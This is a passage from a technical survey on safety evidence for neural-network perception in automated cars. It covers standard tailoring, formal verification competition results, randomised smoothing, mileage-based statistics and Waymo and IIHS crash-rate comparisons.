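The method covers only categories someone has thought of. If nobody lists people carrying large objects, the data can meet every requirement without containing any. Each category also contains a lot of variety, and a hundred images of children at night can't include every coat, posture and background.

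### Explanations as a substitute for inspection

Inspecting a program can show why it gives the right answer as well as whether it does. The reason matters for a network because it may recognise the pedestrians in a test partly from the stripes of the crossing. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a new requirement that developers examine why tests passed or failed.

Several tools can help with this. Some produce a heat map that colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. If the crossing is brightly coloured and the person is not, an engineer has found a fault that the test result did not show. Other tools estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer.

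Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations that describe the network's actual calculation from justifications that a model has learned to produce because people find them plausible. Only the first kind can serve as safety evidence. "Pedestrian because of the legs and head" may describe the picture well without describing how the network classified it.

A reviewer learns much less from even an accurate heat map than from an inspection. The heat map applies to only one image, while a reviewer who reads the braking rule learns how it behaves at every distance. The heat map shows which part of the image mattered, but not what the network would do if that part changed slightly.

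Diviš and Hrúz modelled their approach on the way engineers look for single points of failure in conventional software. They switched off one filter of a CNN at a time by setting its weights to zero, and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. They tested four networks on 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes.

Switching off even the most important filters had little effect on accuracy in two larger networks, VGG16 and ResNet50V2, but losing a single filter could lead to a wrong answer in the smaller MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The most sensitive filters were mainly in early layers that compress the feature maps into a few channels.

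An engineer could use this result to choose a network or decide which weights need the best protection against memory faults. It does not show whether a filter has learned the right thing, because a filter that responds to crossing stripes could also be very important. The researchers had suspected that the critical filters made adversarial attacks possible, but their experiment did not confirm this.

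### Whether tailoring is enough

Salay and Czarnecki nevertheless believe that Part 6 can accommodate trained networks if developers adapt its requirements, which is called tailoring. A good argument for tailoring is that many of the methods that don't apply are specific to conventional programming languages. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should specify the purpose of a method instead of its details. For example, rules about variable names are meant to make an implementation easier to understand. Developers of a network could serve the same purpose by choosing the most interpretable type of model that can do the job.

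The standard already allows some flexibility. If structural coverage is too low, developers must either add tests or give a rationale. Borg and colleagues also point out that the first edition partially exempted software generated from models, so there is a precedent for adjusting the requirements to the way software is developed.

Under the tailored version, developers would apply the usual methods to the inference code. For the weights, they would provide partial specifications and data requirements, justify their choice of model, and show that the loss takes safety into account. They would also analyse how training conditions differ from road conditions. All of this would be useful, and much of it addresses causes of error from the previous section, such as rare cases and domain mismatch.

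Borg and colleagues doubt that changes to the existing standard can close the gap, and conclude that the industry will probably need new standards. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 for AI is a step in that direction. Their view fits the assumption behind Part 6 that rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Decades of experience with inspecting and testing hand-written code support this assumption. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that there was not yet consensus on most of the best practices for machine learning, so in 2018 there was no comparable experience for their replacements.

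Tailoring also leaves open what error rate is acceptable. If the developers have met every data requirement and the detector finds 97% of children at night, an assessor still has to decide whether this is good enough for ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki say the acceptable error rate should follow from the safety requirement and its ASIL, but an ASIL specifies no such rate for software.

In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues consider it unlikely that better training data alone could ever make the error rate low enough for recognition at a high ASIL. They therefore want the standard to require fault tolerance as well, for example a second pedestrian detector with a different design and training data, so that disagreement between the two can reveal an error.

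## Mathematical proof of network properties

A test shows how a network behaves on one input, whereas a verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a set, even an infinite one. Engineers give the verifier the trained network, the set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and usually a time limit. The verifier may return a proof that the property holds for the whole set, or a counterexample, which is an input from the set for which the property fails. If it finds neither in time, it remains unknown whether the property holds for the whole set.

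### A proof by hand

Take a tiny network with one input x and two units, A and B, whose outputs it adds:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

The set contains every x from 0.4 to 0.6, and the property is y ≤ 0.7. Nobody can test every number in that range, but interval arithmetic covers them all by calculating the lowest and highest value at each step. Here 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so unit A outputs between 0 and 0.2. Unit B outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8, but this range doesn't settle whether y can exceed 0.7.

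The limit of 0.8 is too cautious. Unit A reaches 0.2 only at x = 0.6 and unit B reaches 0.6 only at x = 0.4, and x can't be both. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes much of this error:

| Range of x | Unit A | Unit B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

In both halves y is at most 0.7, which proves the property.

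The split works well at 0.5 because unit A switches on there. Below 0.5, unit A outputs zero and y is 1 − x. Above 0.5, the sum simplifies to y = x. Each half is a linear problem with an exact maximum of 0.6. Exact methods therefore branch on units, solving one case with the unit off and another with it on. Unit B needs no branch, because 1 − x is positive over the whole range.

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten such units can give 1,024 cases, 30 can give more than a billion, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier rules out most of these cases in large groups, but nobody can guarantee this in advance for a particular network.

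### From Reluplex to bound propagation

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact method that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools. Its test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions and uses 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs. The method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to contradict each other, such as an input of −0.1 with an output of 0.05, and repairs these contradictions as it runs. It branches on a unit only when necessary, and often it doesn't need to.

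*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

The best current tools calculate bounds first and branch only if the bounds are too loose. They get tighter bounds than interval arithmetic by keeping track of how each output depends on x. The input of unit A, z = 2x − 1, lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and in that range max(0, z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Therefore

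y ≤ 0.5(2x − 1) + 0.1 + (1 − x) = 0.6

The x terms cancel, and a single calculation proves the property without a split. For a lower bound, the tool can replace max(0, z) with any line αz where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 or α = 1 the result is y ≥ 0.4, and with α = 0.5 it is y ≥ 0.5, the true minimum. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts these slopes automatically and includes its branching decisions in the same calculation, which a graphics processor speeds up.

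In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real functions add up from layer to layer, so branching remains necessary. One competition entry, a deliberately simple tool, searched for counterexamples and calculated bounds like these but never branched. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Branching probably accounts for much of that difference, though the tools also differ in other ways.

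### Results of the 2026 competition

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the competition's 24 main benchmarks. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Task | Network and input | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 weights, 5 numbers | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
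| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million weights, 224 × 224 pixels | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection | reduced YOLOv2, 52 × 52 pixels | 5 min on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many units remain undecided, which grows with the set of inputs, than on the number of weights. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the tool proved all 18 of its cases, some of which let only a single pixel change. The traffic sign networks are much smaller, but each pixel value could change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels, depending on the case, and the tool usually found a change that altered the answer.

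These success rates don't predict how many images from a real drive a verifier could handle. The people who propose a benchmark choose its cases, and for several image tasks they removed the ones a basic tool could already prove.

The object detector is the closest of the six to a car's camera software. It is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. The property requires at least one of the network's 845 boxes to still identify the same object with a high enough score under every permitted change to the image. The proof covers only the raw output, before duplicate boxes are removed, and it allows false boxes elsewhere in the image.

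An actual driving detector is far larger. The SSD detector of Shojaei and colleagues takes images of 3840 × 2160 pixels, about 3,000 times as many input values as the small YOLO network. The woman 30 metres away in the earlier camera example was 57 pixels tall, too tall to fit into the YOLO network's 52 × 52 image. The gap is even wider for transformers. The backbone of *Foundation4D*, the best nuScenes detector of October 2026, has about 4,000 times as many weights as the transformers in the table, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the cases for those smaller transformers undecided.

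Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues tested CNNs that sort photographs into ten classes. One trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels classified 84% of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66% that such changes would not alter the network's correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

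### Errors in the verifier

Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in some cases because a counterexample was missing or invalid. α,β-CROWN was one of them, with a single error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false one because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples.

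Rounding causes another problem because many verifiers analyze networks as if arithmetic were exact, while the car's computer rounds after every operation. In a 50-case benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so the tools must have given opposite answers to at least one case. Neither lost points, probably because a rule accepts a counterexample if its output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, without treating the opposite answer as wrong.

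A carmaker that relied on a proof for ASIL D would therefore also need evidence about the verifier, and would have to show that the proof holds for the rounded or quantised network in the car. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one remedy, a robustness checker that its developers have proved correct. The checker handles fully connected networks, not CNNs. Ladner and colleagues also want future verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program could check them.

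### The fortiss highway network

Proofs are most useful when engineers can write down exactly what they want. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, studied a network that suggests manoeuvres on a motorway. The network's 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and acceleration.

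The team wanted to rule out that the network would suggest moving into a lane where there is another vehicle. They introduce the goal with a vehicle on the right, but their published results concern one on the left:

if there is a vehicle on the left, then mean speed to the left ≤ limit

An engineer can write this property as a formula because the 84 input numbers describe objects. "There is a vehicle on the left" means that a few of these numbers lie in certain ranges, for instance that the gap to the nearest vehicle on that side is between 0 and 5 metres. If the input were a camera image, this condition would have to describe every arrangement of pixels that shows a vehicle on the left.

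Cheng and colleagues translated each network into linear constraints, using variables that are 0 when a unit is off and 1 when it is on. A solver then looked for the highest leftward speed the network could suggest when there was a vehicle on the left. The networks apparently had four layers of equal size.

| Units per layer | Highest speed to the left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
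| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 60 | not found | time ran out |

All the networks had learned from the same data, in which the team had looked for such manoeuvres and found none. Even so, one network's worst suggestion was more than four times as fast as another's. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 85 centimetres from the line, and at 2.11 m/s sideways it gets there in 0.4 seconds. Clean training data did not prevent such suggestions, and ordinary tests might have missed them.

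For the largest network, the solver proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s. Proving such a limit can be easier than finding the exact maximum. However, this limit offers little protection, because a car moving sideways at 3 m/s would cross the line in 0.3 seconds.

The property also restricts only the mean of the distribution, and it depends on the object list. If the detector misses the vehicle on the left, the planning network receives inputs outside the set, and the proof does not apply. Still, the case supports the earlier argument for keeping planning separate from recognition.

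### What a proof about an image covers

For networks that process images, researchers usually start with one labelled image x⁰ and a small number ε. They try to prove that

if |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then the network gives x the label of x⁰

Suppose ε is one brightness level. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and each can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. The proof then covers 3⁸¹¹² images, a number with 3,871 digits and far more than any test could cover. It rules out misclassification caused by invisible changes like the one that made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

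However, all those images look the same to a person. None of them shows the pedestrian a second later or in another coat, and the proof does not cover streets that the developers never photographed.

A larger ε does not solve this. In the earlier fog example, a bright wall went from 200 to 184 and a dark coat from 40 to 152, so ε would have to be at least 112. But that range also includes an image in which the wall and coat are both 120, so the coat is invisible against the wall and no detector could find the pedestrian.

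The city car's network must report a pedestrian in every image that contains one within 21 metres. Engineers can't give the verifier the set of all such images, because no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian.

### Proofs about fog, rotation and camera movement

One reply is to describe changes that happen on the road, rather than arbitrary changes to pixels. The fog in the example follows a simple formula, where t is the share of light it blocks:

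new value = (1 − t) × old value + t × 180

The set now depends only on t. With its bias, the edge filter responds to the coat with 480(1 − t) − 100, which is positive as long as t is below about 0.79. A verifier could therefore prove that the filter detects this edge at every fog density up to 79%, and could give t = 0.8 as a counterexample. It could treat changes in brightness in much the same way, as one number added to every pixel. The formula's weakness is that it applies the same t at every distance, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

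Rotation is harder to handle, because each pixel takes its new value from another part of the image, and that value can jump as the angle changes. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculate pixel values at a number of sample positions of the camera and use a limit on how fast they can change in between. If a pixel has the value 100 at 0° and 110 at 1°, and can change by at most 30 per degree, its value between the two angles can't exceed

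(100 + 110) / 2 + 30 × 1 / 2 = 120

The method converts such limits into linear bounds for every pixel, which an ordinary verifier can then use. It works for flat objects such as road signs and lane markings. The formula also holds for objects that aren't flat, such as pedestrians, but only if the camera turns without changing position.

Durand and colleagues tested traffic sign networks from the verification competition on 100 images, with camera rotations of up to 5° and shifts of up to 1 metre. They could not certify any image for any of the six kinds of movement, though the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases, some of which may be safe. A classifier that checks whether a runway is visible from an aircraft was certified for 16% of images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 7 milliseconds, and for 1% when it could turn by 1°. That classifier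 had not been trained for robustness.

Proofs succeed when the movements are much smaller. In a competition benchmark on indoor scenes, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases in which the camera moved by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A car at 50 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second.

Another benchmark comes closer to defining a set of images by their content. A generator network produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, a chosen distance to the vehicle and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate is close enough to the chosen distance. Of 21 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12.

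This gives "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" a mathematical definition, but the definition is a trained network. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, at 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and someone would still have to show that real vehicles look like those images.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it can work with large networks. The computer adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins clearly, a small change to the original image can't overturn the vote. *Position* (2025), a paper subtitled *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, gives the size of change that the vote can withstand as

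r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 10 brightness levels, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then r = 5 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 12.8.

This radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. It allows one pixel value to change by 12 levels if no others change. But if the change is spread evenly over an image of 3840 × 2160 pixels in three colours, each value may change by only 0.003 levels. More noise would increase the radius but also make pedestrians harder to recognise.

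The guarantee is probabilistic because the computer estimates p₁ and p₂ from a sample of noisy copies. At a confidence level of 99.9%, there is up to a 0.1% risk that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong. The confidence level refers to this sampling risk, not to the share of pedestrians the car will recognise.

Smoothing is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that it usually takes thousands of runs per input. If a network takes 20 milliseconds per image, 1,000 runs would take 20 seconds, which is too long for a car to do while driving. *RRISE* replaces the repeated runs with a single run of another network that estimates the radius, but a learned estimate needs its own evidence that it is correct. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls smoothing feasible for large datasets, but lists as an open problem that it can shrink the region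 of inputs that belongs to a class.

### Proofs about detectors

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, and *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. The paper names the main obstacles as box regression, the matching of boxes by intersection over union (IoU), and duplicate removal.

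Their own approach limits how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two images. The limits multiply, so 20 layers that each enlarge a difference by up to 1.5 times could together enlarge it more than 3,000 times. If every layer has a limit of 1, the whole network cannot enlarge the difference. The team rebuilt the SSD detector this way, except for one pooling layer, but did not limit the box regression or change the removal of duplicate detections.

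Lébé and colleagues therefore measured robustness rather than proving it. They trained both detectors on adversarial examples. Under attacks not used in training, theirs scored up to 15 points higher in mean average precision than the ordinary SSD. On KITTI, a set of street images recorded from a car, the design improved robustness and largely kept its accuracy on unaltered images. They did not try transformers because nobody has settled how to limit attention in this way, which gives CNNs an advantage for this method at least.

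*VerifIoU* (2024) verifies the predicted box itself, for a network that places a single box around a runway. Suppose the correct box is 20 pixels wide, and a verifier has shown that each side edge of the predicted box can be up to 2 pixels off, while its height is exact. If the verifier bounds each step of the IoU calculation separately, the shared width is at least 16 and the total width at most 28, so the IoU is at least 16/28, or about 0.57. But these two extremes can't occur together, just as x could not be both 0.4 and 0.6 in the first example. Bounding the IoU as a whole gives the true minimum, 16/20 = 0.8, which proves that the box meets a required IoU of 0.7, while the bound of 0.57 does not.

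The researchers left standard YOLO detectors and the removal of duplicates to future work. They also had not yet determined two parts of the requirement, namely from what distance the detection should be stable and what IoU it should reach.

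## Statistical evidence from driving, test data and simulation

Engineers can estimate how often a car will fail by letting it drive, or by running its network on recorded or simulated situations, and counting the failures. This statistical evidence requires only a sample of situations, whereas a proof requires an exact description of the inputs it covers, which nobody can write for everything a car meets on the street. The estimate is reliable only if the sample is large enough and resembles the driving that follows.

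### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of r per mile, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−rn)

A tester who wants to show that the rate is below r chooses n so that a car with a rate of r or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

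If the car drives this far without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r. This means that a car with a failure rate of r or higher would have at least a 95% chance of failing the test. It doesn't mean that this car has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for US road deaths at the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the distance is

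3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. The formulas in the RAND report also give the distances for other aims:

| Aim | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Injury rate below the human rate, no injuries during the test | 3.9 million |
| Death rate below the human rate, no deaths during the test | 275 million |
| The same, but one death during the test | 435 million |
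| Death rate below the human rate, for a car that is 20% safer and has some deaths | 5 billion |
| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion |

Measuring an injury rate takes far fewer miles of driving than measuring a death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common. These rates are harder to measure for a safer car because it produces fewer events to count.

Showing an illustrative rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would take 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ test hours without a failure, which is 34 years for 1,000 cars driving nonstop. This rate happens to equal the ASIL D target for random hardware faults, but ISO 26262 sets no such target for perception. It is also strict, since the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 mph, 27 times as high.

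The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND calculation assumes the same system and the same pattern of use throughout. This means nobody could change the car during those 34 years. Strigini agrees with the calculation's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free mileage.

Other evidence can shorten the test. If earlier analysis has made engineers 90% sure that the car's death rate is close to zero, and they think that otherwise it equals the human rate, about 69 million miles without a death would raise their certainty to 95%. But they would have to justify the initial 90%, and they can't get such a number for a trained network by inspection or proof.

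### Why image counts mislead

A camera that takes ten images a second produces a million in 28 hours, so a developer can easily quote an impressive number of images, although most are nearly identical to the one before.

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of images. If every miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing someone ten times in a row, for a full second, is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

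But a detector could also reach a 1% error rate by finding 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every image and always missing the hundredth, for example because that person is wearing a large animal costume. The chance that a randomly chosen pedestrian goes unseen for a full second is then 1%, which is 10¹⁸ times as high as with the first detector, even though both have the same error rate per image. Real detectors fall between the two. Since a person's coat, posture and lighting hardly change in a tenth of a second, whatever caused one miss will often cause the next.

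Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent images a sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of images, m is the number of images showing each pedestrian, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same pedestrian. If 100,000 images show 1,000 pedestrians, with 100 images of each, they provide as much statistical information as about 1,980 independent images when ρ is 0.5, and as 1,000 when ρ is 1.

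If the detector missed no pedestrians, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 0.003% for 100,000 independent images, but only below 0.3% for 1,000. Even 1,000 may overstate the number of independent images if all the pedestrians come from a few streets on one sunny afternoon. It is therefore better to count encounters and record for each one whether the detector found the person in time for the car to stop.

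### What a test set has to represent

An error rate carries over to the road only if the test images are like a random sample of what the car will meet in its operational design domain. If the proportions differ, engineers can correct for them:

road miss rate = Σ (share of encounters on the road × miss rate in the test)

The overall miss rate is the sum, over all categories of encounter, of each category's share of encounters multiplied by its miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. On a test set with 90% daytime pedestrians, it misses 2.8% overall. In a robotaxi that meets 40% of its pedestrians at night, it would miss 5.2% at the same day and night rates.

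This works only for defined categories, and only if the examples in each are typical. Night-time images from well-lit shopping streets don't represent unlit roads, however heavily an engineer weights them. The images also have to come from the same camera set-up as the one in the car, to avoid domain mismatch.

The test set must be new to the network as well. If developers put neighbouring images from one drive into both the training and the test set, the test images will be nearly the same as those used in training, so they need to assign whole drives or places to one set or the other. Reusing a test set to choose between versions of a network can also make the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 3%, tests all of them on the same 10,000 independent pedestrians and keeps the best. If their errors are unrelated,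 the best version will typically have a measured miss rate of about 2.7% by luck alone. On a fresh test set, its expected miss rate would still be 3%.

### Scenarios and importance sampling

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also test dangerous situations directly. They describe a scenario, for instance a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and list the quantities that vary, such as the car's speed, the distance to the van, the walking speed, the light and the width of the gap. Ten values for each of these five give 100,000 versions. Developers can run them all in a simulator and repeat a few on a test track with a dummy.

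A pass rate over these versions is not yet a crash rate. For that, engineers need to know how common each scenario is:

crashes per mile = Σ (scenarios per mile × chance of a crash in the scenario)

The frequencies have to come from real driving. A scenario missing from the list contributes nothing to the sum, even if it causes most crashes on the road.

Dangerous versions are rare within a scenario too. Suppose that in only 1 of 100,000 encounters a pedestrian steps out closer than 21 metres, the stopping distance in the earlier example. A simulator that copied real proportions would spend nearly all its time on harmless encounters. Importance sampling makes the rare ones common and then corrects the result:

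crash rate = (1/N) × Σ crash(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

For each of the N runs, crash(xᵢ) is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. p is how likely that kind of encounter is on the road, and q is how likely it is in the simulation.

If half of 1,000 simulated runs are close encounters, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, the real frequency of close encounters divided by their frequency in the simulation. If the car hits the pedestrian in 100 of them and in none of the ordinary runs, the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or two crashes per million encounters. Simulating close encounters at their real frequency would take roughly 60 million runs to reach the same precision.

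The saving depends on knowing which cases are dangerous. That is reasonable for braking, because physics makes short distances dangerous, but a network can fail at any distance. Suppose the network also misses one in 1,000 ordinary pedestrians because of their clothing, and the car hits them. The 500 ordinary runs have a 61% chance of containing no such pedestrian. In that case, the estimate would stay at two per million, although the true rate would be about 1,000 per million.

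### Simulated and real images

Many simulators leave out the camera and give the planner a correct list of objects. This is fast and useful for testing the planner, but it assumes that recognition has worked. To test the network, the simulator must produce images, and the network may react to them differently than to real ones. This happened with the PilotNet networks that had learned to steer using distortions in the simulated images. In simulation, they often shifted sideways by more than half of the recorded driver's offset.

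Developers can check a simulator by rebuilding real scenes in it and running the detector on both versions. Similar overall error rates don't show that the detector fails on the same pedestrians in both. If it misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 50 in the rendered ones, but only ten are the same people, the simulator reproduces the error rate but not most of the individual failures. An engineer who used it to look for weak points would mostly find ones that don't exist on the road.

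When a test driver takes over, there is usually no crash to count, so developers also simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, as Kalra and Paddock describe. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators, lists only one collision in which Waymo's car ran into the vehicle ahead, and it was simulated. Those miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which are much more frequent than severe ones.

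### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo has now driven enough miles without a human driver to count actual injuries, and it is the only operator that publishes the detailed mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Its researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

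Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The crash counts below are taken or calculated from its published figures. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
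|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault. The expected numbers come from police records and mileage estimates for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities has much snow.

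The mileage, 271 million, is now close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but this doesn't show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The calculation requires a test with no deaths, and the published table combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes motorways and rural roads. At 25 mph, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, less than 4% of the 300 million hours in the hourly illustration.

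Waymo's cars also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers overall. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports these results and puts Waymo's driverless mileage in its first four metropolitan areas at 170.7 million by the end of 2025. The fleet therefore drove another 92 million miles in those areas in half a year, about 15 million a month.

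### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators had to report even a scratch, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles.

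| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is clearly better than for human drivers. The sample for pedestrians and cyclists is smaller, and is compatible with a rate either higher or much lower than that of human drivers. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes.

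The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues analyzed the data independently, but it relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, and in July 2026 it was a preprint awaiting peer review. It found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's 82%, but the underlying crash rates differ. Waymo reports 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars, while the IIHS study reports 1.49 and 0.28. The two analyses cover different periods and cities and use different definitions. Combining Waymo's crash rate from one with the human rate from the other would give a reduction of either 55% or 93%, depending on which rates were used.

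Part of the driverless cars' advantage in injuries comes from having nobody inside to hurt, rather than from how they drive. Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty when they crashed. Among crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless cars had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone.

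The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo preferred to compare its cars with a driver who behaves safely, but said that nobody had found a fully satisfactory set of measures for the comparison. A practical reason to use the average anyway is that nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive.

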